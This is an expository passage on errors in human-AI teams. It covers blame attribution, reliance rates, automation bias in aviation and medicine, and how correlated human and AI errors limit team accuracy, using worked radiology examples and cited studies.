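The reasons behind a decision are also easy to lose. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams* cites a study by Kalinin and colleagues (2026), who reconstructed events from microscope records but could not fully recover the operators' reasons for their decisions. A log of actions shows that the scientist approved a step, but it may not show whether they checked it carefully first. Whether they did affects what a warning would have changed.

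Attribution also depends heavily on which alternative action investigators compare with what actually happened. If the standard is perfection, everyone who could have noticed an error becomes a cause of it. A more useful standard is what a competent person, or a system working to specification, would have done with the information and time available. This test requires more judgment, because investigators can disagree about what competence requires.

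The test also treats immediate and distant causes alike. China Airlines Flight 140 would not have crashed if the first officer had not touched the button, or if the crew had recovered properly. Bell and Kozlowski contrast that accident with the 1988 case in which the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The radar operators' mistaken identification led directly to the decision to fire. Both initial errors pass the counterfactual test, but an error that causes harm through a longer chain of events may leave more time for someone to catch it. A designer deciding where to put a check needs to know how directly the error led to the harm, as well as who caused the failure.

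#### When no step was wrong

Some failures have no faulty step to correct. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to repeat "the last sample", meaning the most recent one, and the agent repeats the final sample on the list. Both interpretations are reasonable. Under the counterfactual test, both partners count as causes because either could have been more explicit, but this result explains little about what went wrong.

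Robotics researchers have met the same problem. *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation Between Humans and Robots*, a workshop report, questions whether errors in conversation can always be divided into human and technical ones. In conversation analysis, participants achieve a successful exchange together, so they all share the blame when one fails. Wallbridge, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Errors, Mistakes and Failures in Humans and Robots*, divide errors into human, robot and interaction-induced errors.

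A separate category for interaction errors is useful when it suggests a fix, such as having the agent name the sample before it starts. It is less useful as a default, because blaming "the interaction" when an agent has ignored a clear instruction hides a fault that its developers could correct.

### Cause and blame

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Uber had not adequately assessed the risks of its tests, had supervised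 its drivers poorly and had done too little to counter the inattention that sets in when an automated system usually works. It had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

This would resemble a joint error in the two-by-two table, because both the software and the driver failed. The table has no cell for the company, although its decisions shaped what both of them did. The counterfactual test can include the company. Better software or an attentive driver might have braked in time, and a company that monitored its drivers might have stopped this one from using her phone. The test can include any number of parties, but only those the investigator thinks to ask about.

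The Board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failings among the contributing factors. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors had already found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Whether or not this was fair, it shows that blame doesn't follow from cause alone. Blame also depends on what someone knew, what their duties were and whether they could reasonably have acted differently. The software was a cause of the crash, but it makes little sense to blame it, so any blame for its part would fall on the people who designed, tested and deployed it.

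Accident research has long distinguished the errors of front-line operators from failures that others built into the system earlier. *Team Error in Air Traffic Control*, a thesis on the errors of controllers and pilots, calls the first active errors and the second latent failures. Operators may be able to notice and correct their active errors themselves, whereas latent failures come from design and organisation and stay hidden. Uber's weak supervision and the missing provision for pedestrians away from crosswalks were both latent failures.

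Active errors are easier to see, which can mislead an investigation. *Perspectives on Human Error* recounts that in 1947 investigators attributed military air crashes to pilot error. Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots used the cockpit and found that features of the instruments and controls led pilots to misread situations and take actions they did not intend. The investigators had assumed that the person closest to the failure was its cause. In many human-AI teams, the person closest to the failure is the one who approves the AI's output.

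Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failures a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. Chiodo and colleagues use the idea to warn that a human overseer meant to protect society from a faulty system may instead protect the system, because it can stay in service once the overseer has taken the blame.

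Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five categories. Only one covers the person's own shortcomings, such as fatigue, bias or lack of courage. The others are faults in the machine, badly designed procedures, a poor interface between person and machine, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. Giving a reviewer too little time to react, for example, is a fault in the procedure, even if the reviewer approves the wrong result. Chiodo and colleagues think that trivial monitoring, in which a person can only say "proceed" or "halt", is especially prone to human failures because the person's role is passive, and that these failures can conceal defects in the procedure.

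Sterz and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for effective oversight that help to decide when blaming the overseer is reasonable. The person needs an adequate understanding of the system, enough self-control to act on their judgement, the power to intervene effectively and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Someone who lacked understanding or power because of how the company arranged the work is a poor candidate for blame, however close they were to the failure. The Tempe driver had the power to brake, which does not excuse the company but makes the case against her stronger than the case against a reviewer who had seconds to approve a decision she could not interpret.

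Chiodo and colleagues also claim an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for it. Frequent exchanges with a person make the machine's work easier to follow because they divide one long hidden computation into several shorter ones. But the more the person contributes, the harder it is to say whose decision the outcome was.

The X-ray audit suggests that good records can ease this trade-off. Although the work involved thousands of messages, the audit identified who introduced 356 of the 392 corrected errors, meaning who sent the message containing the mistake. A transcript cannot show who had a duty to check that message unless the organisation assigned the duty beforehand.

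*State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the concept in ergonomics, goes further and concludes that the field must move from individual error to the failure of whole systems. The Tempe crash supports this view, because replacing the driver would not have changed Uber's supervision. But engineers repair a system one part at a time, so they need to know which step failed. Tracing the steps can show them this, and asking who set up the conditions for each step can show how the wider system contributed.

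Labels for errors can also imply who is at fault before anyone has investigated. Google PAIR notes that "user errors" traditionally reflect the designers' view that users have misused the product, while "system errors" reflect the users' view that the product is too inflexible. For AI products it adds "context errors", in which the system makes a wrong assumption about what the user wants at a particular time or place. A recipe app makes a context error if it suggests dinner every evening to someone who works nights and would prefer breakfast.

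The app is working as its designers intended, but its suggestion is wrong by the user's standard. The user has made no mistake either, and the assumption that needs correcting is one the designers built in.

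## When one partner's error becomes the team's error

On the 170 scans where the radiologist and the software disagree, the right answer reaches her report 100 times and is lost 70 times.

An AI-only error can become the team's error through over-reliance. For example, the software gives a false all-clear on a scan where a radiologist has seen a tumour, and she doubts her own reading and signs the all-clear. If she sees the software's result first, she may never form an answer of her own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds.

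A human-only error becomes the team's error through under-reliance when the radiologist misses a tumour, the software flags it, and she looks at the flagged spot and dismisses it as scar tissue. Whatever made her miss the tumour may also make the flag look false. Overconfidence adds to the problem. In *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI.

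### The two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define a rate for each route:

relative AI reliance = human-only errors on which the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all human-only errors

relative self-reliance = AI-only errors on which the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all AI-only errors.

The radiologist switches to the AI's answer on 80 of 110 human-only errors, so her relative AI reliance is 73%. She keeps her own answer on 20 of 60 AI-only errors, so her relative self-reliance is 33%.

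The radiologist can barely tell the software's good advice from bad. She accepts its answer on 73% of human-only errors, but also on 67% of AI-only errors, which means she rejects it on only 33% of them. Someone who accepted the software's answer in a random 70% of disagreements would accept about 70% of its correct answers and reject about 30% of its wrong ones, which add up to 100%. Only a sum above 100% is a sign of discernment, and the radiologist's is 106%.

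The same check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, answering first alone and then again after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong on half of them by design. Among participants who saw the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. These participants therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the participants were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

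The two rates alone don't determine whether a team gains from the advice. Suppose the radiologist keeps the same habits but works with weaker software, with 60 human-only errors and 110 AI-only errors. Working alone, she is now right on 850 scans. With the software, she would correct about 44 of her errors but abandon about 73 right answers, so she would do worse than she does alone.

Whether the radiologist can raise both rates at once depends on the kind of errors the software makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all the software's errors were random, she would do best to follow the more accurate partner every time. Here that is the software, so her relative AI reliance would be 100% and her relative self-reliance would be zero.

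### Automation bias

Over-reliance was a concern in aviation long before it became one in medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates and neglect other information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

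A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing makes an omission error, and one who reports a tumour because the software marked healthy tissue makes a commission error. Both are over-reliance if she would have read the scan correctly alone. In the first case, she relies on the software by taking the absence of a mark to mean there is no tumour, though omission errors are easy to mistake for under-reliance because the person does nothing.

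Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) summarises it, and the NASA report gives the details. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers programmed it to fail to announce six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others. They told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

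| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses when the aid worked (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid caught 97% of the events that it failed to flag for the other group, so nearly all the extra misses in the group with the aid were AI-only errors that people would have caught unassisted. The aid still helped overall. It increased correct responses by about 11 on the 88 events where it worked and reduced them by about six on the 12 where it failed. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students who used it did hardly better than if they had followed it every time.

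The students who used the aid relied on it too much even though they underrated its reliability, so excessive trust does not explain these results. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but on average these students put both figures at about 82%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce these errors and the usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address them all.

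Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, supports that warning. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction significantly changed the number of commission or omission errors. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Their omission errors did not fall. One likely reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but have nothing to prompt a check when no instruction appears.

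Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. When asked later, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Recent evidence from clinicians

Doctors also do worse with bad advice, but how much of this is over-reliance depends on what they would have done without any advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse in the group given errors, but the gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the missed benefit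 of the correct advice the other group received.

The same problem affects a much-cited study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Such large drops are strong evidence that wrong suggestions influenced even experts, but the radiologists may have got some of these mammograms wrong anyway.

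*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the errors physicians made because of an AI from those they would have made anyway. Thirteen family physicians held 260 voice consultations with AI-simulated patients, chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, the physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not, after statistical adjustment. Most of the agreement with the AI's mistakes would therefore have occurred even if the physicians had not seen its diagnoses.

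The remaining 17 percentage points are a rough estimate of how often the physicians adopted the AI's mistake, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some of those physicians may have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which would not be over-reliance in the narrow sense. Across all consultations, physicians had the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. In *AISIM*, a medical imaging study with a similar comparison, people had 3.8 times the odds of matching a wrong AI suggestion when they used the tool, though the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.8).

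*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives more detail because it recorded clinicians' first answers. The clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and could revise each one after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. The published counts imply that they switched on at least 84% of human-only errors and kept their answer on about 70% of AI-only errors. These rates sum to over 150%, so the clinicians were much better at telling good advice from bad than the participants who judged hotel reviews.

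After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 right answers. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinicians' original answer. A study limited to cases where the clinicians and the AI initially disagreed would have missed those 33.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found something similar in examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while a correct suggestion led them to correct a wrong first answer in 8%. Not all of the 16% was under-reliance, because some examiners had started with the right answer and then dropped it. Experts did this significantly more often than non-experts.

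Warnings about individual cases may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other AI models' judgement. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's. The overall score does not show whether they rejected more bad advice or accepted more good advice, so it is useful to report both rates.

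### Are absurd errors easier to catch?

If an AI labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon", anyone who looks at the photograph will see the mistake. AI-specific errors might therefore be the easiest for a human partner to catch. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018) offer some support for this in *People and AI See Things Differently*. They argue that people and machines perceive the world differently, so they are unlikely to err on the same cases and each has a chance to correct the other. They cite the 2016 cancer-detection test as evidence, but they say the partnership in it was simulated. The gain also depends on knowing whose answer to follow in each case.

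Amershi and colleagues also explain why the same differences can hide a mistake. Some driver-assistance systems detect moving objects but ignore stationary ones. A driver who assumes that the car detects everything she sees has no reason to brake early for a fire engine parked in the road. The car gives no sign of its mistake, and by the time the mistake is obvious, it may be too late to act. Amazon's Alexa speakers once began laughing in quiet rooms because they had detected a command that nobody had given. The owners could hear that something was wrong but couldn't perceive the cause.

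No experiment appears to have compared how often people catch AI-specific errors and humanlike ones. To recognize an absurd answer, someone has to look at the case as well as the answer. The flight simulation suggests that even obvious errors can go uncaught. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although these contradicted gauges that the students knew to be accurate.

For a person to catch an AI-specific error, the answer also has to be one that can look absurd. "Gibbon" does, but "no tumour" looks ordinary even when the software reached it for a strange reason. A radiologist is therefore more likely to catch these errors when the software has to name a diagnosis or mark a location.

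### Trust after a visible error

Catching an AI's mistake may also affect what a person does on later cases. In the flight simulation, students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka interprets these figures as showing that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the signs in her table do not support this. The correlations also do not establish that noticing mistakes made the students more careful, because careful students may have noticed more mistakes.

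A failure can affect later reliance more than a run of reliable performance does, at least in laboratory studies of automated aids. Whether this change in reliance helps depends on the person's starting point. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a tutorial showed people that the AI's advice could be wrong. The tutorial improved reliance among people who had overestimated their own ability, possibly because it also corrected their view of themselves, but it could make reliance worse among others.

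General distrust of the software can increase the total number of errors. Suppose the radiologist reading the 1,000 scans sees the software make a glaring mistake and afterwards accepts its answer half as often when they disagree. She now adopts 20 of its errors instead of 40, but she corrects 40 of her own instead of 80, so her total rises from 160 errors to 180. She would have done better to learn which scans the software reads badly and distrust it only on those.

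Even well-targeted distrust can become outdated. Amershi and colleagues point out that after developers retrain a model, users may still distrust it in situations it now handles well. They may also still trust it where it has started to fail.

### Bounding both failures over several rounds

A designer cannot set a person's reliance rates directly, but can control what the AI shows. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose a way to control this during a conversation. In each round, the person lists some candidate answers and sends a message, and the AI replies with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop, and the true answer becomes known afterwards.

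The method limits two kinds of AI error. "Counterfactual harm" occurs when the AI's list omits the true answer but the person's list included it. This may lead the person to give up a right answer. A "complementarity error" occurs when the person's final list lacks the true answer and the AI's list does not supply it. Users choose a target rate for each, ε for harm and δ for complementarity errors.

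To build its list, the AI gives every possible answer a probability p and includes the answer if 1 − p is no higher than a threshold. There is one threshold, τ, for answers already on the person's list and another, λ, for answers that are not. After each problem, the system updates the first threshold as follows:

new τ = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

Here E is 1 if harm occurred on that problem and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. An error raises the threshold, so the AI's later lists include more answers, while a success lowers it slightly. The second threshold works in the same way with δ. Noorani and colleagues prove that after T problems the share with counterfactual harm is at most

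ε + (1 + η)/(ηT),

with the same margin above δ for complementarity errors. If η is 0.1, the margin is 11 percentage points after 100 problems and 1.1 points after 1,000. The proof makes no assumptions about how the person behaves or how difficult the problems are.

Unlike the two reliance rates, these limits apply to the AI's lists and not to the person's decisions, so someone can still drop a right answer that the AI has kept. The limits also differ in counting errors as a share of all problems. If the person has the right answer on half the problems, a 5% limit on harm lets the AI omit that answer on up to 10% of those.

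Noorani and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, a medical task, a language model took the human's role, so the results are weak evidence about real doctors. The second involved 50 people and 1,000 interactions. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. They then saw the AI's list, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their range. After a second list from the AI, they gave a final answer.

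Participants worked with one of three randomly assigned versions of the AI. Version A had a harm target of 5% and a complementarity target of 50%. Version B allowed more harm (30%), and version C allowed more complementarity errors (70%). The observed error rates were close to their targets. With version A, people abandoned a right answer 5.1% of the time when the AI's list kept it and 35.3% of the time when the list omitted it. With version B, people who started without the right answer found it 35.8% of the time when the AI supplied it and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

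Those contrasts probably overstate the AI's influence, because the AI may omit the right answer mostly on difficult images, where people would be less sure of their answers anyway. The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. People abandoned right answers more often with version B than with version A, and recovered missed answers more often with A than with C. So the stricter limits improved people's decisions, at least when counting shapes.

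The method would be harder to use in a hospital because it needs the true answer after each problem to adjust its thresholds, and a biopsy result can take weeks. Its lists also suit questions with a known set of possible answers, and Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks may need another way of expressing uncertainty.

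## Joint errors and what they mean for system design

In the 90 joint errors, the radiologist and the AI are both wrong, so a team that can only choose between their answers will make at least 90 errors, even if the radiologist settles every disagreement correctly. A designer can lower this minimum by making the partners err on the same cases less often, or allow the team to go below it by providing a way to reach an answer that neither partner gave.

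On a yes-or-no question, joint errors also come without warning, because two partners who are both wrong must agree. The radiologist and the software agree on 830 scans, and 90 of those answers (10.8%) are wrong. An agreed answer is still more reliable than hers alone, since her error rate over all the scans is 20%. But if their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on 710 scans and been wrong on only 30 of them (4.2%). Someone who knew both partners' accuracy and assumed independence would therefore estimate the risk of error in an agreed report at less than half its real value.

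### Measuring the overlap

Partners who make many mistakes will share some by chance, so a measure of overlap has to allow for that. One such measure is the correlation between their errors, called phi:

φ = (J − e_H × e_A) / √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_A(1 − e_A))

Here J is the share of joint errors, and e_H and e_A are the error rates of the human and the AI. For the scans, φ is (0.09 − 0.03)/0.143, or 0.42. A value of zero means the errors are independent, and a negative value means joint errors are less common than they would be if the errors were independent. With these error rates φ can't exceed 0.84, its value if the radiologist misread all 150 scans that the software gets wrong.

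Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a second measure, error consistency, for comparing people with image-recognition networks. It starts from the share of cases on which both partners are right or both are wrong, and applies Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The radiologist and the software are both right or both wrong on 83% of the scans. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71%, of scans. κ is therefore 0.12/0.29, or 0.41, which means the pair shows 41% of the consistency possible beyond chance. φ and κ are close here because the two error rates are similar.

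Geirhos and colleagues found that people's errors were barely more consistent with those of the networks of that time than expected by chance in two of three experiments, while the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of newer image models on distorted pictures, reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models.

Low scores like these can make a team look more promising than it is. Suppose the hospital buys software that makes only ten errors, all on scans that the radiologist also misreads. κ is then only 0.08, even though every error the software makes is a joint error. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that error consistency with humans has to approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using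 decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency in the 2020 experiments to the gap in accuracy between people and networks. A designer who wants to know the floor should count the joint errors directly, and use φ or κ only to compare pairs with similar accuracy.

Both measures also ignore which wrong answer each partner gave. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two models that are always wrong but give different wrong answers get a perfect consistency score of 1. Their own measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which suits the design problem better.

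### Why partners fail on the same cases

Some cases are hard for both people and software. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scans are so faint or misleading that the radiologist misreads 80% of them and the software 55%. Each misreads 5% of the other 800, and their errors are independent within each group. The radiologist then makes 160 + 40 = 200 errors, the software makes 110 + 40 = 150, and they share 88 + 2 = 90. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for all 60 extra joint errors, even if the radiologist and the software read scans in completely different ways.

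Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. The method dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. But if each pair shares a tenth of its failures, that happens on one to three inputs in 10,000, or about 30 to 100 times as often.

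Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program failed independently. Each version ran on a million test inputs, as the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts on his blog, and many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. Some supporters of multiversion programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued more generally that no experiment could show that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

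Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, brought this way of thinking to human-AI teams. Their case study concerned a person who examines breast X-rays for cancer with the help of a computer. They modelled the reader and the machine as two parts of one system, each a possible safeguard against the other's failures, and let the difficulty of the X-rays vary. The reasoning comes down to one equation. If h and a are the chances that the human and the machine err on a given kind of case, then

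share of joint errors = average h × average a + Cov(h, a).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when cases that are hard for one partner tend to be hard for the other. In the example of faint scans it is 0.06, which raises the expected number of joint errors from 30 to 90. The covariance can also be negative. If the software did best on the scans the radiologist finds hardest, the pair would share fewer than 30 errors, so a designer can hope to do better than independence.

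Human and AI errors can also overlap because both rely on the same evidence. If a radiologist and the software read the same image and the tumour lies outside the frame, neither can find it, even if they analyse the image in different ways.

The software may also have learned its mistakes from people. Developers often train diagnostic software on images that radiologists have labelled. If those radiologists regularly mistook a certain kind of tumour for scar tissue, the software will learn to do the same. If the developers also test the software against the radiologists' labels, these shared mistakes will count as correct answers, and an audit won't find them.

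Some errors look joint only because the person saw the AI's answer first. Suppose the radiologist sees the software's answer before she starts to read the scan, and it sways her on 30 of the 60 AI-only errors. Anyone who records her opinion at that point will count 120 joint errors instead of 90. The extra 30 are cases of over-reliance, and the hospital could prevent them by having her read the scan before she sees the software's answer.

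### A claimed limit on correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* that when the correlation between the two partners' errors is above a threshold, ρ*, no rule that combines their answers and confidence scores can be more accurate than the better partner. They reason that such a rule can help only when the partners disagree and the more confident one is more likely to be right. When errors are highly correlated, the partners disagree mainly on cases where both are unsure, so their confidence is a poor guide to which one is right.

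With a_low and a_high for the lower and higher accuracy and e_min for the lower error rate, the threshold is

ρ* ≈ e_min × (a_low − a_high + a_low × a_high) / (e_H × e_A).

For the radiologist and the software, the threshold is 0.15 × 0.63/0.03, or 3.15. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula doesn't rule out a gain for this pair and gives no other information about it. For two equally accurate partners, the threshold exceeds 1 when both are right more than about 62% of the time. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that the formula is exact only for partners who do little better than chance, yet they apply a simplified version (ρ* ≈ accuracy) to partners who are right 80% of the time. This gives a threshold of 0.8, while the full formula gives 3.2. They also write that more accurate partners need a lower correlation, although the threshold rises with accuracy in both versions. The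 detailed proofs are in an extended version of the paper.

There is another reason to doubt that any such cliff exists. Suppose two equally good partners each have a noisy impression of the case, the noise follows a bell curve, and their confidence reflects the strength of the impression. Averaging the two impressions then removes a little of the noise, unless the noise is identical. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists, both 75% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.8, who could not improve by combining their answers. On the bell-curve assumption they could, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point. The possible gain shrinks as overlap increases, and a gain that small is negligible for most purposes.

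The paper's data also fit this gradual picture. Across 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, pairs below the estimated threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs at or above it gained 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Error correlation helps predict which pairs will gain, so it is worth measuring before deployment. However, the pairings were calculated from stored answers, and Guo and colleagues exclude conversations in which partners arrive at new answers.

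### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can limit the gain and, worse, make a person more confident than the evidence warrants. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their signals are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI has only reread the test results that the doctor used, so that its flag repeats hers, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the flag as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83.1%.

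Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people made it when combining information from several sources. They also cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

Their model describes what the mistake costs. The person and the AI each estimate a quantity by averaging pieces of evidence, and a share q of the AI's evidence is also known to the person. The precision of an estimate says how closely it pins down the true value. Write p₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, p_H for the person's own evidence, p_A for the AI's, and T for the sum of the three. A person who knows how good the AI is but ignores the overlap then has an expected squared error of

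1/T + 2q × p_A/T².

The first term is the error she would have if the evidence were separate, and the second is the error added by overlap. If less than half of the AI's evidence is familiar to her, its advice always helps. If more than half is familiar, the advice helps only when p_A exceeds (p₀ + p_H)(2q − 1), and a weaker AI increases her error.

The table applies the model to a case where p₀ and p_H are both 1 and the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's evidence. Lower numbers are better.

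| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

The person who ignores the overlap should decline help from the weakest AI, accept it from the middle one and leave the decision to the strongest. The person who accounts for the overlap benefits from each of the three and always outperforms the AI alone.

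Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This holds only if the AI has enough new evidence to draw on. In this example, the AI overtakes the assisted person at a precision of about 1.1, so she would stay ahead if the available records could raise its precision only to 1.0. The model also assumes bell-curve noise, squared error and a person who knows the AI's precision exactly, and Amin and colleagues haven't tested it on human decisions, so its thresholds are best treated as illustrations. The risk of counting evidence twice doesn't depend on these assumptions, as the example of the two flags shows.

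### Choosing a less accurate AI

A hospital might do better with software that makes more errors, as long as fewer of them are errors the radiologist also makes. Suppose it can replace its software with a product that gets 180 scans wrong instead of 150 but errs independently of the radiologist. The number of scans that both the software and the radiologist get wrong would fall from 90 to 36, and oracle accuracy would rise from 91% to 96.4%.

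However, the radiologist would face 308 disagreements with the new software, up from 170. If she still accepted 73% of the software's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones, she would make about 177 errors, compared with 160 now. If she instead matched the clinicians who diagnosed ear images, who accepted about 84% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, she would make about 105 errors with the new software and 126 with the old. If she kept accepting 73% of right answers, she would need to reject at least 53% of wrong ones, up from 33%, for the new, less accurate software to be the better choice.

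Evidence from real teams, such as the book-review task described earlier, supports the same conclusion but is limited. Some experiments with panels of language models test it more directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better and combined the verdicts by majority vote. On one set of questions, adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. On another set, it rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%. It is worth accepting somewhat less accurate panel members if their errors differ from the others', but how much less accurate they can be has to be measured on the task in question.

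### Training the AI for the team

Developers can also train an AI to differ from people in useful ways, instead of hoping to find such differences in a finished product. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models to focus on cases that people find difficult and leave people the cases that are difficult for the model. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that developers should train an AI to maximise the value of the team's decisions, even though the resulting AI may be less accurate by itself.

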